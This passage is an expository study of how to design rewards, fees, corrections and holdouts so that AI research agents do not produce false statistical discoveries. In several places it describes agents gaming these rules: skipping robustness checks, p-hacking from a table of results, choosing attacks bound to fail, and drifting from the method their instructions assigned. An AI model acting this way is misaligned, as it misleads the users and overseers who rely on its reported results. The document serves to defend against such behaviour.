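An agent that runs its own experiments can recover the lost power by collecting more data, since even a thousand tests only triple the sample it needs. The threshold can also affect how much data the agent chooses to collect. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models companies that choose whether to seek approval and how much evidence to collect. In the model, a looser threshold can lower a company's chance of passing if the cost of evidence rises faster than the revenue that evidence brings.

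These incentives are strongest in training, where the reward changes the model. After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, so a charge can affect its behaviour only through what it reads in its instructions or in the harness's output. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* suggests that such text can be enough to change behaviour, since naming a significance level had an effect, but the experiment covered only three commercial agents and two signal strengths.

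### The work an agent would drop first

Charging for tests could discourage robustness checks. An agent that has run only one test can claim a result with $p = 0.02$. If it repeats the analysis without outliers and then with other covariates, and the harness counts all three versions, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0167 and the claim fails. A harness can avoid this by not charging for checks that the claim must pass. But an agent rewarded for claims would still have a reason to skip them, because a check can invalidate a claim but never add one. The user therefore has to both exempt the checks and require them.

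Charging for tests could discourage diagnostics for the same reason. *Fisher-R1* describes a task about whether tumours with more mutations also have higher purity (the share of cancer cells in the sample). A few extreme observations made a linear regression highly significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but used the regression anyway and reported a false discovery. A rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, correctly showed no significant relationship. If a harness charged for every p-value, it would charge an agent that ran both tests twice as much as one that ran only the misleading regression.

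Science loses most if agents stop testing unlikely hypotheses. Suppose an agent earns a point for each claim that survives a Bonferroni correction, and its best hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. Testing that hypothesis alone earns 0.425 points on average. Adding a second hypothesis lowers the significance threshold for both to 0.025, which reduces the average score from the first by 0.056 points. The second test raises the agent's expected total only if its hypothesis has more than about a 4.5% chance of being true. An agent that maximises its reward would not test a less likely hypothesis, however important the discovery would be, unless the developer awards more points for important claims.

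### Running out of budget

Online procedures can discourage exploration even more, because early failures reduce the agent's chance of detecting later effects. Under alpha-investing with an initial budget of 0.05, an agent that risks a tenth of its remaining budget on each test has about a 50% chance of detecting the effect in the table on its first test. That chance falls to 27% after 20 failures in a row, 8% after 50, and below 1% after 100.

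A discovery would add 0.05 to the budget and restore most of the lost power. But discoveries become less likely as the budget shrinks, so the agent can end up still allowed to test but with almost no chance of finding anything. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Long runs of failures are normal in exploratory work. If one hypothesis in twenty is true, this agent has about a two-in-three chance of making no discoveries in its first 20 tests.

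An agent that has learned to avoid alpha-death (running out of its error budget) would spend that budget on safe hypotheses, as would an agent trying to game the procedure. Correcting for all the tests together at the end of the run prevents early failures from blocking later tests, provided nobody needs to act on results before then.

### Charging for claims or for tests

A correction for multiple testing can lower an agent's score only if the agent makes a claim, whereas a fee per test also penalises exploration that ends without one. Suppose a significant result earns one point and each test deducts 0.1. An agent that tests twenty reasonable ideas and honestly reports that none worked scores −2, while an agent that does nothing scores 0. With a correction and no fee, both would score 0. Knowing that twenty ideas failed can be valuable, but training with the fee discourages the agent from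 running those tests.

The fee also sets a minimum probability for any hypothesis worth testing. If a test has 80% power and a hypothesis has probability $\pi$ of being true, the expected gain from testing it is

$$0.8\pi + 0.05(1-\pi) - 0.1,$$

which is positive only if $\pi$ is above 6.7%. The 4.5% minimum under the Bonferroni correction is similar, but there the agent was protecting a good hypothesis. An agent with nothing to protect loses nothing by testing long shots under a correction, whereas the fee applies regardless.

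The fee protects the reader less than one might expect. An agent that tests only hypotheses with a 7% chance of being true still profits from each test, and about 45% of its significant results are false.

There is no well-known example of a research agent trained with a fee per test, so predictions of how one would behave are based on arithmetic like this and on economic theory about people and companies.

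### Economic models of who should be allowed to test

Economists ask what threshold a regulator should set when the people who run the tests profit from passing them. The simplest answer comes from Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. If a trial costs $C$ and approval is worth $B$, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to gain $\alpha B - C$ from a test at level $\alpha$. Setting

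$$\alpha = \frac{C}{B}$$

makes the trial unprofitable for that company, so it stays away. For an average Phase III drug trial, the last large trial before approval, Tetenov puts this level at about 15%. That is looser than the usual standard, because an expensive trial already deters companies with bad drugs.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show how a fixed significance threshold can fail when profits vary. In their example, a trial costs \$10 million and uses a 5% significance level. If approval is worth \$100 million, a company with a useless drug loses \$5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth \$1 billion, it gains \$40 million on average, so it runs the trial. If companies test twenty useless drugs for every effective one and trials have 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. Lowering the level to 0.5%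 makes testing a useless drug unprofitable again.

More generally, Bates and colleagues recommend making the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. For example, the regulator could limit how much profit a company may make from its drug and raise the limit as the evidence improves. They prove that companies never profit on average from testing useless drugs if and only if the reward is at most the trial cost multiplied by an e-value, the measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The regulator can apply this rule without knowing how many companies have useless drugs.

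For several hypotheses, the answer depends on how costs grow. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, consider a researcher who tests $m$ treatments or subgroups and gains $b$ for each success. If none of the treatments works, the researcher expects $m\alpha b$ from false positives. Setting that equal to the research cost $C(m)$ gives the level

$$\alpha_m = \frac{C(m)}{b\,m}.$$

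If the total cost is the same however many hypotheses the researcher tests, this is a Bonferroni correction. If each test adds the same cost, the number of hypotheses $m$ cancels out and no correction is necessary, because the researcher already pays for each test that could produce a false positive.

Real studies fall in between. Viviano and colleagues use published costs of drug trials and assume that a significance level of 5% is right for a single test. They calculate a level of 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, and it never drops below 1.4%, however many tests there are. The formula gives these figures if 72% of the cost of testing one treatment is fixed. In field experiments on poverty programmes, adding treatments raised costs only slightly, and the recommended correction was close to the standard one.

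McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, drop the assumption that anyone can see how many tests the researcher ran. Their researcher keeps collecting new samples and testing them until a result is significant or an outside event, such as lost funding, ends the project. Let $\gamma$ be the probability of completing each attempt before that happens. A threshold that gives each test a false-positive rate of $s$ gives the reported result a rate of

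$$\frac{s}{1-\gamma(1-s)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$ and the usual 5% threshold, the reported result is a false positive 21% of the time. A stricter fixed threshold makes the researcher search for longer, so the correction has to allow for that response. A threshold of about 0.01 brings the rate back to 5% and raises the average number of attempts from 4.2 to 4.8. McCloskey and Michaillat therefore recommend testing at a fifth of the intended level. The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2024), bases that figure on medical research.

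A stricter standard can encourage more searching if it stays the same no matter how long the search lasts. A correction based on a log of tests removes that incentive because the standard tightens with every test.

### When a test costs almost nothing

The economic models rely heavily on the assumption that research is expensive. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), copies of Claude Code each examined six hypotheses about financial markets, at a median cost of \$3.17 per agent, or about 53 cents per hypothesis. If a user values a significant finding at \$1,000, Tetenov's rule sets the significance level for a single test at about 0.0005, the same as a Bonferroni correction for a hundred tests. As the cost approaches zero, the level does too, and eventually no claim could pass.

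That conclusion is too severe if the data were expensive and someone collected them to answer the question. Recruiting and treating the burn trial's patients costs the same whether the agent later tests one outcome or fifty. Only the computing cost grows with the number of tests, and it is tiny. In the model by Viviano and colleagues, this is almost exactly the case that calls for a full Bonferroni correction.

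The rule of using a fifth of the significance level doesn't transfer to agents either. McCloskey and Michaillat estimated $\gamma$ at between about 0.73 and 0.91, based on how often funded studies end without results. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each further test ($\gamma = 0.99$), a threshold of 0.01 produces a false positive about half the time. Keeping that rate to 5% would require a threshold of 0.0005, and the agent would run 95 tests on average. If nothing ever stops the agent, no finite threshold on the test statistic is strict enough. A complete log avoids this problem because it lets reviewers count the tests instead of guessing how many were run.

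A developer can also replace the missing cost during training by setting both the reward for a claim and the fee for a test. A fee of 0.05 points per test and a reward of one point reproduce the case in which Viviano and colleagues recommend no correction. But they assume that the researcher specifies the experiment in advance, and they deliberately leave out p-hacking. The fee would therefore not account for an agent that picks its one charged test from a table of results, or a user who keeps restarting a finished model.

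Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, offer a less discouraging kind of fee. The agent pays once to open a hypothesis, then collects data for as long as it likes without further charge. It can receive payments along the way as the evidence reaches set milestones. Suppose entry costs one point, and the agent earns 10 points if its accumulated e-value ever reaches 20 and another 50 if it reaches 100. If there is no effect, the chances of reaching these milestones are at most 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, so the expected payment is at most

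$$\frac{10}{20} + \frac{50}{100} = 1,$$

and the agent cannot expect to profit by opening a hypothesis that it knows to be false.

Chugg and colleagues think of the entry fee as the cost of setting up a research programme, but a developer could deduct it from a training reward. The scheme would suit an agent that runs live experiments, because looking at new data adds no charge, but not one that keeps reanalysing the burn data, because the milestones lose their guarantee without new patients.

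### Rewarding accurate p-values

A training reward need not depend on significance at all. *Fisher-R1* describes agents with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, trained on simulated datasets for which the developers had already calculated the right answer. The agent could run any number of analyses before giving its final p-value and conclusion. If its output was in a valid format, its reward was

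$$0.9\,e^{-|z(\hat p)-z(p^*)|} + 0.1\,r_c,$$

where $\hat p$ is the reported p-value, $p^*$ is the reference p-value, and $r_c$ is 1 if the agent reached the right conclusion at the 0.05 level and 0 otherwise. The function $z$ converts a p-value to the corresponding two-sided z-statistic, which the reward caps at 5.

This reward is lower when an agent reports a more impressive result than the data support. If the reference p-value is 0.20 and the agent searches until it can report 0.03, it earns 0.37 instead of 1. The reward does not penalize exploration itself, so the agent has no reason to skip a diagnostic that might lead it to a better method.

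The developers tested the agents on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that reached the right conclusion, and the percentage that also gave a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.03, for example, any p-value between about 0.008 and 0.05 counts as close.

| Model | Easy: conclusion | Easy: p-value too | Hard: conclusion | Hard: p-value too |
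|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |

Training helped a small model match or slightly beat GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, on most of these measures, but two-thirds of its attempts at the hard tasks still failed the stricter standard. Much of the improvement was in basic competence. Across all 425 tasks, training reduced operational failures from 185 to 36, but wrong choices of method only from 50 to 29.

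P-Bench sets one hypothesis per task and does not test corrections for multiple comparisons. Its reward also requires a reference answer, which an open-ended search for new findings doesn't have. A developer could extend P-Bench by simulating datasets with many variables, a few of which have real effects, and scoring the agent's whole list of claims. Both missed effects and false claims would lower the score, so the agent would have a reason to keep exploring.

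### Rewarding attempts at refutation

Another option is to give credit for some of the tests that a fee would discourage. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that if an agent can produce analyses with almost no effort, it can try to refute them just as easily. They would treat a result as incomplete until it includes the best attempt to prove it wrong. Authors would submit code that others can run, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

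Fa and Culjak gave two AI agents the same American health survey to show how easily agents can produce conflicting results. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods. The first reported a small association ($p = 0.0006$), and the second reported none ($p = 0.855$).

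The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent's estimate was a decrease of 0.0045 points on the depression scale for each unit of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.0050 to an increase of 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, and an agent aiming for a null result can often get one by choosing an imprecise method.

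This matters for any reward based on refutation. An agent rewarded for refuting claims could use weak tests and treat every non-significant result as a refutation, much as the model in Balani and Panda's experiment dismissed a real effect when asked for brutal criticism. An agent rewarded for attacking its own claims has the opposite incentive, to choose attacks that are bound to fail. A developer could have separate agents make and attack the claims, and score the critic on simulated data, where it would gain credit for refuting false claims and lose it for rejecting true ones.

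Fa and Culjak propose a standard for reporting and review but do not test it as a training reward. They argue that reanalysis is not enough, because only new experiments can rule out many alternative explanations. They would treat an agent's findings in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until someone runs those experiments. An agent could then search widely without each test counting against a final claim. Where a new experiment is impossible, data held out from the search could provide a more limited test.

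## Exploring freely on one part of the data and testing on the rest

When nobody can run a new experiment, the harness can hold back part of the existing data. In the burn trial, it could randomly assign 100 of the 200 patients to an exploration set and keep the other 100 as holdout data. The agent can run as many tests as it likes on the exploration set. It then finalizes its claims and the code for testing each one, and the harness runs that code once on the holdout data. Only these final tests count towards the correction.

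A p-value from the holdout is valid however the agent searched, because the holdout patients had no influence on the choice of test. Nobody has to count plots, tables or the comparisons an agent makes in its reasoning text. The risk score built from ten meaningless measurements often stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction for the logged tests, but it would be significant on new patients only 5% of the time.

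### Half the patients or all the charges

The drawback is a smaller sample for the final test. The table shows the power to detect an effect that one test on all 200 patients would detect 80% of the time. The calculations assume a normally distributed test statistic and Bonferroni charges.

| Patients in the final test | Tests corrected for | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.05 | 80% |
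| 200 | 5 | 0.01 | 59% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.005 | 50% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.0025 | 41% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.0005 | 25% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 28% |

One test on half the data has about as much power as each of ten charged tests on all of it. By this measure, splitting the data is better than charging only if the agent runs more than about ten tests. If the agent also uses the exploration set to choose which direction of effect to test, it can run a one-sided test at 0.05 on the holdout, which raises the power to 63% and lowers the break-even point to about four tests.

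This comparison assumes that the agent takes the right hypothesis to the holdout, but half the data may suggest the wrong one. Suppose only one of twenty independent hypotheses is true, and the agent takes forward whichever looks strongest in the exploration set. It picks the true one about 44% of the time, so its overall chance of confirming the effect is 23%, compared with 41% if it tests all twenty on the full data and corrects for twenty tests. Taking the best five forward doesn't help, because although the true hypothesis is among them 78% of the time, correcting for five tests brings the overall chance to 22%. With a hundred hypotheses, splitting the data and picking the strongest succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 25% for testing them all on the full data with the correction.

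The comparison also assumes a Bonferroni correction for every charged test. Ten t-tests that share most of their patients would keep roughly 70% power on the full data if an auditor used a permutation-based correction instead.

Both omitted factors favour charging, so the break-even point of ten overstates the case for splitting when the agent works through a list that someone can count. Splitting does better when the list is very long and the agent has other reasons to prefer some hypotheses, such as knowledge of how burns heal. Most of the agents in the simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues counted about 300 tests. Correcting for 300 tests leaves 17% power, so splitting does better if the agent takes the right hypothesis forward more than a third of the time. Splitting is also safer when no count covers the whole search, as with the risk score.

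### Split samples in economics

Economists have proposed similar designs for human researchers. *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) describes one in which researchers send their dataset to an independent third party, who randomly divides it into a training sample and a testing sample. The researchers get only the training sample. They can revise the analysis after comments from colleagues, editors and referees, and once a journal accepts the paper, the final method is applied to the testing sample. The journal publishes those results, whatever they are.

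In simulations by Fafchamps and Labonne, splitting the data gave more power than a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit to their tests before seeing any data. In an earlier version of the paper, Fafchamps and Labonne (2016) explain that splitting reduces the risk of leaving relevant hypotheses untested. A plan keeps the whole sample for the final test, but it can't include an effect that nobody thought of beforehand. An agent that is charged for each test on the full data can still add a test for such an effect later, so the simulations support splitting over charging less strongly than they support splitting over a plan.

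*Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* reports that an improved split-sample method rejects 90% as many hypotheses as the best possible pre-analysis plan when all the hypotheses are equally plausible and interesting. When they differ in plausibility or interest, a hybrid method can outperform any pre-analysis plan. In the hybrid, researchers specify the most important and plausible hypotheses in advance and use a split sample to find and test others.

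For an agent, the harness can act as the third party and run the final test immediately, so the user doesn't need to wait for a journal.

### Several claims on one holdout

If the agent submits five claims together, the harness can test each on all 100 holdout patients and correct for five tests. The correction is harder if the agent sees the result of the first claim before it chooses the second, because the holdout has then influenced the search.

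Sargsyan's separate validation samples avoid this. The agent can see the full result of one test before proposing the next, because the next test uses different rows. But each of $m$ hypotheses gets only about $1/m$ of the validation data. Sargsyan's system found all three real improvements on an artificial dataset much larger than the wine data. It had 6,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, which a straight boundary separates badly. The real improvements gave p-values between 0.00005 and 0.0008, each below its LORD threshold, and the two useless changes each gave a p-value of 1.

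A holdout can also serve for several tests if the harness reveals very little about each result. *The Generic Holdout* proposes returning only a yes or no for each claim, with no p-values or estimates. There are then at most two possible second claims, four possible third claims, and so on. Five successive claims must come from at most $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ possibilities, and a Bonferroni correction for 31 tests covers them all.

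The correction is smaller if the harness stops at the first success. Each later claim is then tested only if all the earlier ones failed, so there is only one possible sequence of five claims, and a correction for five is enough. The table compares these options for an effect that a single test on all 200 patients would detect 80% of the time.

| How the harness tests five claims on 100 holdout patients | Threshold | Power per claim |
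|---|---|---|
| Agent submits all five together | 0.01 | 28% |
| Agent sees only yes or no, and testing stops at the first yes | 0.01 | 28% |
| Agent sees only yes or no, and testing continues | 0.0016 | 12% |
| Each claim gets its own 20 patients, and the agent sees everything | 0.01 | 5% |

The power in the second row applies to any claim the harness tests. Using separate samples to let an agent learn from each confirmation therefore takes a lot of data, and it makes sense only when data are plentiful.

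### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a holdout that can answer many more questions. The agent has full access to the training data but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Each query is a function that gives every record a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier labels it correctly, and the agent wants the average. For each query, Thresholdout follows these steps:

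1. Calculate the average on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, return the training average. The agent learns only that its figure roughly holds up.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with some random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the agent can't work out the holdout average by submitting queries close to it. Together, the two kinds of noise provide differential privacy, which means changing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. The agent therefore learns very little about individual records and can't easily tailor its hypotheses to them.

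Unlike the error budget of an online procedure, this budget shrinks only when the agent overfits. An agent whose findings on the training data are sound can therefore make a very large number of queries. In theory, that number can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size.

To show the danger, Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 holdout records and 10,000 variables, none related to the label. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. This is much like the risk score, except that the analyst also checked each variable on the holdout. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout,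 the reported accuracy was close to the true accuracy. In a second simulation with 20 weakly predictive variables, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and the researchers say the proof's constants are not meant for direct use. Their simpler formula gives a requirement of about 14 million records for a holdout to answer 100 queries to within 0.1, allowing for up to ten overfitted queries and a 5% chance of failure. The experiment's settings may work well for a large machine-learning dataset. With 100 burn patients, chance alone can move an average by several percentage points, and the added noise would hide most effects worth finding.

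### Data thinning

Splitting by rows is awkward when there are few rows or when each one matters. Data thinning instead divides the information in each observation between the two parts. Suppose a hospital recorded 40 infections among its burn patients. The harness tosses a fair coin for each infection, which might put 22 in the exploration data and 18 in the holdout. If the original count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events at a constant rate, the two counts are independent. The harness can do this for every hospital, so all of them appear in both parts.

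A normally distributed measurement $X$ with known variance $\sigma^2$ can be thinned in a similar way. The harness draws random noise $W$ with the same variance and forms

$$X_1 = X + W, \qquad X_2 = X - W.$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same mean as $X$, and they are independent because their covariance is $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = 0$. The agent explores $X_1$ and the harness tests the claim on $X_2$. Both variables have variance $2\sigma^2$, so an average of thinned values from 200 patients is as precise as an average of original values from 100, and the final test again has 51% power.

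Thinning therefore saves no information. Its advantage is that both parts include small or unusual groups, such as the only hospital in a region. But unlike random splitting, it depends on a model of the data. If infections come in outbreaks, the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows and the two parts are positively correlated, so a chance pattern in the exploration data will tend to reappear in the holdout.

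### A logged search with a later holdout

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a complete log with a holdout. Its protocol, adapted from Andrej Karpathy's open-source project autoresearch, uses four files: written instructions, fixed evaluation code, a script that holds the method under study, and a log of every attempt and its outcome (kept, discarded or crashed). The agent may edit only the script.

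The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. A simple average is notoriously hard to beat. Shin ran Claude Code three times with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, now superseded, and scored all 661 attempts from those runs on 65 quarters ending in 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, then scored each run's final rule on those 36 quarters.

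The table gives each rule's typical forecast error (root mean squared error) as a ratio to the simple average's, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether the rule beats the average on the holdout.

| Run | Attempts | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 | Holdout p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 | 0.177 |
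| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 | 0.852 |

Two rules still beat the average on the holdout, and one did worse than the average. The search scores were far too optimistic, since the best rule's improvement shrank from 49% on the search data to 19% on the holdout. Anyone choosing between Runs 1 and 3 by their search scores would have picked Run 3, which did worse than Run 1 on the holdout.

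None of the improvements on the holdout is statistically significant. Shin notes that 36 quarters of correlated errors give the tests little power and treats the p-values as descriptive. The failure of Run 3 is also uncertain. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer sources with revised growth figures, the run's relative error on the holdout fell from 1.089 to 0.962.

The instructions told the agent to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled. All three runs drifted away from the assigned method as improvements became harder to find, which is visible in the log but not in the holdout results. Run 2 ended with a rule that ranks the forecasters and corrects for their recent bias. That correction accounts for most of the rule's success on the holdout, where the same rule without it had a relative error of 0.990.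 A reader who saw only the final score might have credited the method that the agent was supposed to tune.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to measure things, for example by labeling thousands of documents before a statistical test. They can then change the prompt until the labels give a significant result that supports their claim. Holding out documents helps only if nobody has tried prompts on them, which is hard to prove when researchers can run the model on the documents at any time.

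*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes holding out the model instead of part of the data. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, then publicly registers the prompts, settings and statistical test, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The final analysis uses the first eligible model released afterwards, so the researcher cannot have tuned the prompts to it.

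The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive food diaries had fewer calories, and the second day was the right answer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They called a result a hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

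When a combination produced a hack on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73% overall. The researchers had also preregistered their own study, and of the seven hacks on the last model before registration, only one carried over to the first eligible model released afterwards. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

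The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks that prompts fail to transfer. With 100 diaries, a model that chose at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so 69% of hacks would disappear on the next model by chance alone. Only two of the diary results reached the 59% needed for statistical significance. The review task is better evidence that prompts often fail to transfer, but about a quarter of its hacks carried over. Preregistration for the next model therefore reduces false findings but doesn't limit them to a stated rate such as 5%.

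The method also does little about the kind of search an agent performs on the burn data, because a new model is a new instrument only when the model itself produces the measurements. If the agent's code finds $p = 0.01$ in one subgroup, the next model will get the same p-value by running the same code on the same patients.

### Where splitting fails

Small samples are the most obvious problem. The survey of attitudes to immigration that Gunsilius and colleagues used covers 46 countries, so each half would have only 23. One unusual country could determine what the agent notices in one half or whether the claim passes in the other. A replay correction keeps all the data in the reported test, but it requires rerunning the agent hundreds of times.

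Dependent records can make the holdout almost a copy of the exploration set. If the burn data contain ten photographs of each wound and the harness divides the photographs at random, nearly every patient will appear in both parts. The harness has to keep each patient's photographs together, and it should also keep each hospital's patients together if the claim is meant to apply to new hospitals. For economic data, the usual choice is to explore earlier years and test on later ones, as Shin did, although conditions may change between the two periods.

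Any flaw in how the data were collected also affects both parts. If nurses knew who had received the drug and recorded milder scars for those patients, the drug would appear to work in both the exploration set and the holdout.

If the data are public, the model may have learned the holdout during training, and a sandbox can't undo that. Shin warns that, for the growth figures, Opus 4.6 may have learned about events after 2016 even though the holdout was not in its working folder. An agent with internet access could also download the figures, so the harness should block access during the search. Private data avoid both problems, as do data collected after the model's training ended.

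A holdout becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the user sends the agent back to explore after each failed claim and tests every new claim on the same patients at the 0.05 level, the risk of a false positive grows as it does with repeated sessions. Starting a new session with a new random split doesn't solve this, because the agent's notes or the user's instructions may be based on data from patients who are now in the holdout. The harness therefore has to keep one fixed split for each dataset and record every use of the holdout.

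### Free exploration with charged confirmation

A harness can combine splitting with charging, much like the hybrid in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*. Suppose the user of the burn data mainly wants to know whether the drug speeds up wound closure but would also welcome unexpected findings. The user can divide the permitted error of 0.05 between the two aims:

1. Before the session, the user declares the test of wound closure and gives it a threshold of 0.04. The harness will run it on all 200 patients.
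2. The agent explores 100 patients without charge, using any plots, subgroups or models it likes.
3. The agent submits a short list of further claims with the code for each. The harness freezes the list.
4. The harness runs the declared test on all the patients and the listed claims on the other 100, sharing the remaining 0.01 among the claims.

The two error allowances add up to 0.05, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, even though the declared test and the tests of the listed claims use some of the same patients. The agent must submit its list before it sees the result of the declared test, because that result depends partly on the holdout.

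If the drug's effect on wound closure is large enough to give a test at the 0.05 level 80% power, the declared test still has 77% power. A single unexpected finding of the same strength has a 28% chance of passing, and if there are two, each has a 20% chance. The user can also list the claims that fail as leads for a future trial.

The charge in this scheme depends on how many claims the agent submits. An agent can therefore run a diagnostic, a robustness check or an unlikely hypothesis test on the exploration data without making its final claims harder to support. The harness must still keep a log, but the log has to provide less evidence for confirmation. An auditor needs to know that the agent never read the holdout, that the list of claims was complete before the final tests ran, and that nobody had used the same holdout before.
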